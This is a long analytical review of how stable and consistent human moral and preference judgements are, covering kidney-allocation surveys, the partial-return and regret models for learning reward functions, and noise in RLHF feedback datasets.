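A person could give stable answers to six questions and still change how they decide in general. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 73 per cent for models of different people. People's decisions in one session therefore seem to match their own decisions in another only slightly more often than they match other people's.

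This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. The models of single sessions were fitted to only 60 answers each, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, so the single-session models contained more estimation error. To gauge this error, the researchers simulated a participant who always applied the same rule, giving the kidney to the patient who had waited longer, using the number of dependants if the waits were equal, and so on through the features. Models fitted to separate sessions of this participant agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. More than half of the 20 points of disagreement would therefore arise even if everyone were perfectly consistent.

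Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people's way of deciding changes between sessions. But their invented participant never made random errors. A real person who kept the same rule and occasionally answered at random would also fall below 89 per cent, so this result alone does not distinguish a changed rule from random error.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features, up to five sessions and an average gap of about 45 hours between sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and entered the analysis. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. These figures may understate the instability, because the people who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who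 left, and many of them saw each repeated pair only six or eight times.

People's answers were more stable on the repeated pairs that involved few trade-offs. In one of the easiest pairs, patient B was better on seven features and patient A was better only on years of life gained. In one of the hardest, A had waited longer, had no criminal record, had a normal weight and could work more, while B had more dependants, would gain more years of life, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

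Keswani and colleagues also allowed for chance when comparing a person's models from different sessions. Two models that each choose A half the time would agree on half of all pairs even if they had nothing in common. The measure is

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Stability is 1 when two such models agree on every pair and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, so two models that agree on 80 per cent of pairs have a stability of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Pure noise should not produce this trend, because a random error is as likely an hour later as a week later. Some people therefore probably changed how they decided, though the effect is small.

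The researchers then split people at the median on the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. This put 147 people in the more stable half on both, 153 in the less stable half on both, and about 50 in each mixed group. A median split labels half of the people unstable however consistent they are, so the group sizes do not measure how common instability is. The groups are more useful for comparing how people changed.

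One such comparison concerns how many features people used. If w₁ to w₈ are the shares of a person's decision that depend on each of the eight features, the researchers calculated

entropy = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + w₈ ln w₈).

Entropy is 0 for someone who uses one feature, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. It fell from session to session among people with stable answers, who came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. It changed little among people with unstable answers, who continued to use many features. People who were unstable on both measures also kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

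### The ceiling on prediction

Unstable answers limit how well any model can predict them. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that two answers to the same question match is

s² + (1 − s)².

At 86 per cent stability, a predictor that repeats a person's answer from one occasion will be right on the next 76 per cent of the time (0.74 + 0.02). One that always gives the person's usual answer would be right 86 per cent of the time. No predictor can do better, because the remaining variation is random by assumption.

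Real people differ in how stable their answers are. This raises the match rate slightly, because some people never change their answer and so always match. With this variation at the level found in Study Two, a person's two answers to a contested pair would agree nearly 80 per cent of the time. The ceiling on predictions stays at 86 per cent.

A model that makes the same prediction for everybody has a much lower maximum accuracy. In the second contested pair, it could be right at most 53 per cent of the time, by always predicting A, while a model of each person could reach 86 per cent. In the later study, Keswani and colleagues trained one model for each person and also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers combined. GPT-2 made more errors in all four groups, perhaps because it made the same predictions for everybody.

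The accuracy of a model also depends on the mix of questions. Stability averaged about 93 per cent across all six repeated pairs in Study Two, so a model that was right 89 per cent of the time on a similar mix would be close to the ceiling. The same figure would be poor if all the questions were easy, and implausibly high if they were all contested. To judge a reported accuracy, a researcher needs to know how stable people's answers are on the kind of questions used in the test.

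In the later study, prediction errors were more common for less stable participants, as the ceiling implies. Models of individual people had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants in the less stable half on both measures than for those in the more stable half on both. For GPT-2, the difference was 5 points. Much of this increase would appear even if the unstable participants had fixed views and answered noisily, so it is weak evidence that they changed their minds.

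The ceiling assumes that the order of the answers contains no information. Someone who chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five would have a stability of 50 per cent, yet a model that took account of the date could predict every answer. Such a change makes a model go out of date. Keswani and colleagues looked for this by training models on one session and testing them on later ones. Among people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training for three of the four sessions used. The increase was modest, roughly zero to two percentage points each time the number of questions doubled.

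Asking the same question twice in a session is another way to separate noise from change. If a person's answers differ as often within a session as between sessions a week apart, the likely cause is noise. If the answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, the person has probably changed their mind or was in a different mood.

### Thresholds and simple rules

Some of a model's errors come from its form and would remain even if people always gave the same answers. The usual model gives each feature a fixed weight, so every extra year on the waiting list counts the same. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys and found that many did not reason this way.

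Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a straight line cannot represent. Some cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years. Others considered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. People also ignored differences they considered small, or used a feature only to break a tie.

The five-year threshold may partly be a product of the interview. The researchers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several used that fact to set their threshold. With different background information, the same people might have reported a different rule, as the idea of constructed preferences would predict.

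A small example illustrates what happens when a linear model is fitted to a threshold. Imagine someone who gives priority to anyone who has waited at least five years and is otherwise indifferent to waiting time. A survey shows her pairs of patients who have waited one, four, six or nine years and are otherwise alike. When both patients are on the same side of the threshold, she tosses a coin. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a single weight for each year of waiting gives a weight of about 0.45, and the following predictions:

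| Years waited by the two patients | How often she chooses the longer wait | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 4 and 6 | 100% | 71% |
| 6 and 9 | 50% | 79% |
| 1 and 6, or 4 and 9 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 and 9 | 100% | 97% |

The model is more confident about the choice between six and nine years, where she is indifferent, than about the choice between four and six, where her rule is absolute. Its accuracy does not reveal this error. If it always predicts the longer wait, it is right in five cases out of six on average, and a model with her exact rule could do no better, because the remaining errors come from her coin tosses. A researcher would have to compare the predicted and observed percentages for each pair to find the problem. The error becomes serious when other features matter. If one patient has waited six years and another nine, she might want the kidney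 to go to whoever would live longer with it, but the model could give it to the other patient because of a three-year difference that she does not care about.

When people decide by a single feature, pooling their answers misleads researchers in a different way. Suppose 60 per cent of people look only at age and prefer the younger patient, while 40 per cent look only at drinking and prefer the lighter drinker. Each person tosses a coin when the patients are the same on the feature that person considers. The younger patient then wins 80 per cent of the time when both patients drink the same amount, and the lighter drinker wins 70 per cent of the time when both are the same age. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these figures with a weight of 1.4 for being young and 0.8 for drinking little, even though nobody weighs both features.

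Nobody in this population compares age with drinking, but these weights suggest that people consider both and care somewhat more about age. The model still passes an obvious test, predicting that 63 per cent will choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker when 60 per cent actually do. It does worse when one patient is both younger and a lighter drinker. It predicts that 90 per cent will choose that patient, but everyone does.

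Even when a model is fitted to one person's answers, an ordered rule can look like a trade-off. Someone might always choose the patient with more dependants and consider years of life gained only to break ties. If no patient in the survey gains more than 25 years, a linear model with a weight of 26 for each dependant and 1 for each year gained will reproduce every answer. But the model also implies that 27 extra years would outweigh one dependant. The person never accepted that exchange, and no pair in the survey could have revealed the error.

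### Choosing a better model and better questions

If the threshold is known, the researcher can replace years of waiting with a yes-or-no feature, whether the patient has waited at least five years, and fit the same model again. But each person may have a different threshold, or none. Keswani and colleagues argue from their interviews that models should be able to represent such individual rules without fitting the noise in how people apply them.

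More flexible models can learn thresholds from the answers, but they need more data. Boerstler and colleagues tried random forests, which combine many small decision trees and can represent a cut-off at any value. In Study Two, random forests fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 83 per cent for linear models. With only 60 answers per session, some of the rules a flexible model finds will reflect chance patterns in those answers.

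Asking people to describe their rules could help, though their descriptions may not match their choices. In the five-session study, Keswani and colleagues compared how important people said each feature was with its importance in the fitted models. The mismatch was largest among people whose answers were stable, probably because they called many features important while relying on only a few. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the stated or the fitted importance is wrong, since a feature can matter to someone and still rarely decide the outcome.

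Another approach is active learning, in which a program chooses each new question based on the answers so far, usually one whose answer the current model cannot predict. This can make many questions unnecessary, because asking about a pair with an obvious answer adds little information. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard questions that reveal most about how people decide are also the ones they answer least consistently. A program that concentrates on these questions will collect a higher share of unreliable answers than a random survey would.

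The wrong kind of model makes this worse. The linear model in the waiting-time example is least certain when the waits are nearly equal, such as one and two years or eight and nine. The woman would choose at random in both cases, so her answers would be uninformative. The useful question compares a patient just below five years with one just above, but the linear model treats that pair as no more informative than any other pair one year apart. Some random questions are therefore worth keeping, because they can uncover a rule that the model does not allow for.

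### Which answer should count

When someone chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday, the designers of an allocation system have to decide which answer to use. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as those made after reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. But the choices alone are often consistent with either kind of change. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have tired of reading eight lines about each patient.

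If tiredness was the cause, there is a good case for using the first answer, because the person was still fresh and was considering more of the information. The first answer is also unaffected by repetition. But it may come from someone who had never thought about the problem before. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the same conversation, which suggests that some people revise their first answers within an hour of thought.

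The case for using the last answer is that people often discover what they think by making choices, and respecting their views normally includes letting them revise those views. A person who rewrites a will expects the latest version to apply. But people rewrite wills deliberately, whereas a survey answer is last only because the researchers stopped asking. If someone has switched between A and B throughout, one more session could easily reverse their last answer.

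A considered answer is one a person gives after seeing their earlier answers, learning the relevant facts and explaining their reasons. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons because even several sessions of choices did not reveal why people changed their answers. But the conversation can influence considered answers, as the experimenter's persuasion did in the 1971 betting experiment. An interviewer who points out an inconsistency may help someone find their real view, or may only make them uncomfortable enough to give a more consistent one. Having a different interviewer ask again later would give some idea of which had happened.

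The choice also affects how to combine a person's answers. If someone has changed their mind, it makes sense to give recent answers more weight, because an average would mix the old view with the new one and describe neither. If someone's answers vary at random, averaging them all is better, because recent answers are no more informative than old ones and ignoring the old ones wastes data. Using the same method for everyone will therefore give wrong estimates for some people.

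For decisions about kidneys, the considered answer seems the best one to use, even though it costs more to collect. The patients bear the consequences, and it would be hard to justify refusing one of them a kidney by citing a choice that someone made in nine seconds and might not have repeated. If a person still wavers after thinking it through, the most accurate record may be that they find the two patients about equal, an answer these forced-choice surveys did not allow. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients are not indifferent even if the person choosing is, so the system still needs a fair way to decide, such as a lottery or a rule that everyone knows in advance. The algorithm that Freedman and colleagues tested would instead always favour the patient with the higher score, however small the difference.

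## Learning a reward function from comparisons of short paths

A model of kidney choices can go wrong by assuming that people weigh every feature when they actually apply thresholds. A similar problem arises in training AI agents that take many steps, such as robots or characters in a game. A reward function gives each step a number of points, and the agent learns to collect as many points as it can. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so researchers often infer one from people's judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one common version, a person watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. An algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes the answers most probable, which requires an assumption about what people compare when they watch the segments.

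### Partial return and regret

Most researchers assume that people compare partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within each segment. If R_A and R_B are the partial returns of segments A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with partial return as the score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V for the most reward an agent can still collect from a given position. An agent that collects R during a segment can reach a total of at most R + V(end), so

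regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_B − regret_A))).

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so V(start) is −5. In segment A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in segment B it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the first formula predicts an even split. After segment A the agent is three steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. After segment B it is seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. The second formula predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.98.

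When chance affects the result, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but also some regret, because the ticket loses money on average. The formula above describes tasks without chance. For other tasks, Knox and colleagues replace each step's actual result with the average result.

### The delivery game

To find out which assumption describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. The workers learned the rewards as sums of money, including $50 for reaching the destination, a $50 loss for hitting a sheep, and a cost of $1 or $2 for most moves. The workers then compared pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

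The researchers knew the reward function, so they could calculate each model's prediction for every pair. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. Tossing a coin scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses mean that partial return typically gave the chosen answer a probability of 54 per cent, and regret 57 per cent. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because people could call two paths the same, and no model of this kind can beat a coin toss on those answers. The researchers had also designed the game so that the best route was hard to see, which makes regret harder for people to judge.

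Partial return would have another weakness even if people followed it perfectly. In the five-step example, suppose each step gave a reward of 1 instead of -1. Both segments would have a partial return of 2, and the formula would again predict an even split. Adding the same amount to every step never changes a comparison between segments of equal length, but it can change which behaviour is best. An agent that receives 1 per step should wander forever instead of reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to identify the best behaviour, while answers based on partial return may not be.

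Comparisons based on partial return can be even less informative when people never make mistakes. Suppose a person can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares partial returns without error will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing third. If people made occasional errors, the algorithm could learn about the size of the prize from the error rate, because people make fewer errors when the difference between the returns is larger.

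In the delivery game, the researchers had to collect extra pairs, including ones where a path ended early, to make the partial return model work. Without them, that model produced driving worse than random moves. With them, both models always led to near-optimal driving when the algorithm had about 180 answers or more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often.

### What the algorithm learns from the wrong assumption

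If people answer according to regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will still find numbers that explain the answers, but they will be each step's optimal advantage instead of its reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*). The optimal advantage is the regret with a minus sign. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it has a reward of −1 and the agent needs another step, also with a reward of −1, to undo it. The algorithm therefore learns rewards of 0 and −2, although the true reward is −1 in both directions.

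This mistake does less harm than one might expect. An agent that maximises the learned numbers still takes the shortest route, and it learns faster because it gets immediate feedback on each step. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

The missing constant can still cause problems, because comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish rewards of 0 and −2 from rewards of 1.5 and −0.5. With the second pair, the agent gains 1 every time it steps away from the goal and back, so it would never arrive. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether the highest total reward from going in a circle was positive or negative predicted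 which agent did better. Including segments that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The learned numbers also depend on the map. If roadworks closed the direct route, a reward of −1 per step would still lead the agent to the best detour, but the learned numbers would keep penalising it for moving away from the old route. A test on the original map would not reveal this error.

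### Changing how people compare paths

Researchers who find that a model describes people badly usually look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the model instead. They used the delivery game to test three interventions:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it. This can't work in practice, because calculating these figures requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn.
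- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice questions. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

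| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
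| Training, then a new game | regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

*Accuracy is the share of answers that match the target model's prediction when the model makes no random errors.*

Showing people the quantity had large effects, but the groups didn't judge the same mix of paths. A second round of collection, which used only pairs in which one path ended early, supplied 46 per cent of the partial-return group's pairs and 21 per cent of the control group's. If those pairs were easier to judge, they could account for some of the difference. The training and question experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

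But those experiments were small. Each person gave up to 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated the answers as independent observations. This overstates the certainty of the results, because answers from one person tend to be alike. In the training experiment, the researchers also replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups for failing checks on understanding and attention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The people who remained may therefore have differed between groups in more than their training.

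Even so, the effect of training people to use partial return is hard to dismiss, since it appeared in both games. Training people to use regret made no difference in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired, and those trained in regret did report more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

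Changing the question made answers fit partial return better but had no clear effect on how well they fit regret. The paper's summary table lists accuracy for regret as improving, but it falls by about a point in the detailed figures. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, agreement with regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent when people were asked the question about decision-making, though this difference could be due to chance.

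Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained in partial return followed it much more closely than the control group did, but the algorithm learned worse driving from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information partial return leaves out. A person who judges only the score so far ignores where the van is heading, which is often what the algorithm most needs to learn.

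### Whether this fits people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. This is their reply to the concern that training people to suit an algorithm defeats the purpose of asking them what they prefer. In their view, a person already has a reward function in mind and can use either partial return or regret to choose between paths. This seems reasonable for the change of question, because "Which path do you prefer?" does not specify whether to judge the result so far or the decisions. They add that even a perfect model of human choice might be too hard for an algorithm to use.

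The researchers also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the game better. If so, one group's answers should have been the easiest to predict under both models. Instead, in the three main experiments, each group's answers were the most predictable under the model the researchers had steered it towards.

But these experiments cannot show that the interventions leave people's own preferences unchanged, because the researchers assigned everyone a reward function with exact dollar values. In ordinary use nobody knows the person's reward function, so a developer could not tell whether training had changed it. The training also replaced the question of which path people preferred with one close to arithmetic, about which path had the highest "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". People trained to use partial return rated how often they agreed with that rule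 at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. Many in the partial return group were apparently applying a rule they only partly accepted.

The reply also depends on people having a settled reward function before anyone asks about it, and research on constructed preferences gives reason to doubt that they do. Training therefore seems easiest to justify when people agree on the goal and only have to judge how well an agent pursues it, as in the delivery game. It is harder to justify for moral questions, where researchers also need to learn how people decide.

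### How much a small error matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. Most of the theory concerns demonstrations, where an algorithm infers rewards from what a person does instead of from comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the common models before the inferences become faulty. They treat this problem separately from ambiguity, which arises when different reward functions lead to the same behaviour and would remain even with a perfect model.

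*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the algorithm infers a badly wrong reward function. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two candidate reward functions. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

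The encouraging result limits the error. If D is the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ 2D / c.

Here c describes how sharply the evidence favours one reward function over its neighbours. With c at 0.5 and D at 0.01, the expected error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves this limit. The result requires c to be above zero. In Hong and colleagues' example, this means that making chocolate more rewarding must never cause someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. They found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

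The limit gives little reason to trust comparisons of short paths. When adding a constant to every reward does not change the probability of any answer, the evidence does not favour any value of the constant, so the equivalent of c is zero. The gap between partial return and regret can also be large, as in the five-step example, where the two models predicted 50 and 98 per cent.

*Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulations to show how a larger error can lead an algorithm to infer the wrong rewards. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward without noticing a bigger one further away. An algorithm that assumes she sees everything infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much to her. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. Learning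 the right model of her irrationality from the same behaviour is also difficult. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm which looks for the simplest combined account of a person's goals and decision-making can always arrive at a useless one.

### Single answers and longer conversations

The choice between partial return and regret matters much less when people judge a single answer from a chatbot. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point, so V(start) cancels out. If the conversation ends after the answer, V(end) is 0 for both. The difference in regret then equals the difference in reward, and the two formulas give the same prediction.

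In a longer conversation, partial return and regret can predict different preferences. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't mention her country. One answer guesses the country, which is worth 2 now and allows at most 3 more later. The other asks where she lives, which is worth 0 now but allows up to 8 later. Partial return predicts that 88 per cent of people will prefer the guess. Regret predicts that 95 per cent will prefer the question, because the guess falls 3 short of the best possible total and the question can still reach it.

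Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and several other chatbots trained them to maximise the score of each answer separately, as if later turns did not matter. This looks like a mistake if the score is a reward, but it is correct if people think ahead when they compare answers, because the score then already reflects the later turns. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, but the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to add up scores over a whole conversation. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not show how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, so a chatbot trained on the total might learn to prolong conversations or cut them short for no good reason.

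## Feedback on chatbot answers, and the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Developers who use human feedback to train chatbots usually work in three steps. First, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is best, or give each one a score. The developers then train a reward model to predict these judgements, so that it can score answers nobody has judged. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

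When people compare answers in pairs, the reward model is usually a version of the Bradley–Terry model. If g_A is its score for the answer a person chose and g_B its score for the other, training adjusts the scores to reduce

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(g_A − g_B))).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's score is 1 higher than the other answer's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. The formula has no term for how the person chose, so a random click affects the scores as much as a considered judgement does.

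This procedure assumes that people have a preference between the answers, that the task records it, and that combining many labels gives the right result when people disagree. Researchers have often questioned the last assumption, because disagreement may come from real differences in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the first two in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on research into non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no view on the question. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is clearly better, but doubt that they do on questions about harm, neutrality or controversial advice.

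### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed to test repeated questions, so the researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They did this with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

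The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the other pairs, people were scoring different answers and had good reason to give different scores. To find how often people scored identical answers inconsistently, one would also need to know how many of the 547 consistent pairs had identical answers.

The PRISM figure also depends heavily on how the pairs are selected. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use the same similarity threshold of 0.9 but count 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9 per cent are inconsistent. This larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM participants saw up to four at once. If so, most of the extra inconsistency only shows that people liked some answers more than others.

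In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected people to score one prompt as more harmful. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. When the researchers analysed these four pairs separately, they classed about 106 observations as consistent because the person had scored the prompt they expected to seem more harmful over 15 points higher. The same observations make up nearly half of the 240 in the headline figure.

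The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of inconsistency. About 29 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and other people might disagree. The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so some raters may have seen a real difference between rapidly increasing a reactor's reactivity and maximising its power.

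### Explanations for the inconsistent scores

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example of an answer | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
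| Measurement artefact | 4 | a reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | a reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The researchers reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a standard greeting, so the wide range of scores must come from people who had no view. A person might value the reply about Kanye West for its balance on one occasion and find it evasive on another. A high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt suggests the person didn't read it.

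These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and one criterion was whether a person could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for the categories, but it largely follows from the criterion. They acknowledge that they cannot tell a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference by the scores alone. Because they classified only inconsistent cases, 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in feedback data.

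PRISM's design suggests another explanation for the scores. Someone who sees four greetings at once may score them relative to one another, so the same greeting could get 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside three better ones, even if the person's preferences were stable.

In some of the 44 cases, the person may have rated both answers on the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same chatbot, and short answers can be identical. One of the prompts was "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", which a person is unlikely to have typed in two different conversations. The filtering steps that Ghafouri and colleagues list would not remove two identical answers from the same screen. People who see such a pair may assume they are meant to tell the answers apart, and so move one slider further than the other. The resulting label would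 still be meaningless, but it wouldn't show that anyone's view had changed over time.

### Removing inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency matters in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores.

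They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. According to the main text, using only the half of raters with lower ratios flipped the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to the appendix, it flipped 17 prompts, and using only the half with higher ratios flipped 11. Dropping half of the raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the useful figure would be how many more flip when the inconsistent raters are dropped.

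The larger problem is that the prompts within a theme are different questions. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mild to severe. A careful rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which gives a variance of 800. Another rater scores all five 100, which gives a variance of 0. If random sets of scores have a variance of 1,000 for both raters, their ratios are 0.8 and 0. Filtering would favour the second rater, who did not distinguish between the prompts. A high ratio may therefore result from either unstable views or attention to differences between prompts.

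People with lower ratios also scored prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But the measure itself could produce some of this relationship, because someone who gives nearly every prompt in a theme the top score will have both a low ratio and a high average. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but it is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

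Even with a better measure, a flipped verdict is not necessarily more accurate. The next step would be to train reward models on filtered and unfiltered labels and compare the results. Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on trained models an open question.

They also respond to the objection that the inconsistent labels come from people who weren't paying attention. They reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, which makes general carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out lapses on particular items. Another objection is that checking is too expensive. They answer that repeating a few items would be enough to find the least reliable raters. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on tasks with answers that a program can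 check, but expect developers to keep using it for safety and personalisation.

The most serious objection is that a good statistical model can already handle noisy labels, for example by estimating each rater's error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four categories need different treatment because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some. This is a good reason to find out which kind of noise a dataset has. But random labels may do little damage to the final scores. If people choose at random between two greetings, the reward model will score the greetings about equally, which seems right. Errors that most raters share are more dangerous because, as with the Moral Machine's voters, they don't average out.

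### Ratings that disagree with rankings

The format of the question can also affect the labels, as it did in the early experiments on preference reversals. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They collected ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 7, and comparisons of answers in pairs, with ties allowed. When they converted the ratings into comparisons, the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6 per cent of 500 pairs.

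Most of the mismatches involved a tie, so the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. In 45.0 per cent of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 per cent. A seven-point scale produces many ties, especially when people give the top score freely, as they did here. Someone who rates two answers 6 can still prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

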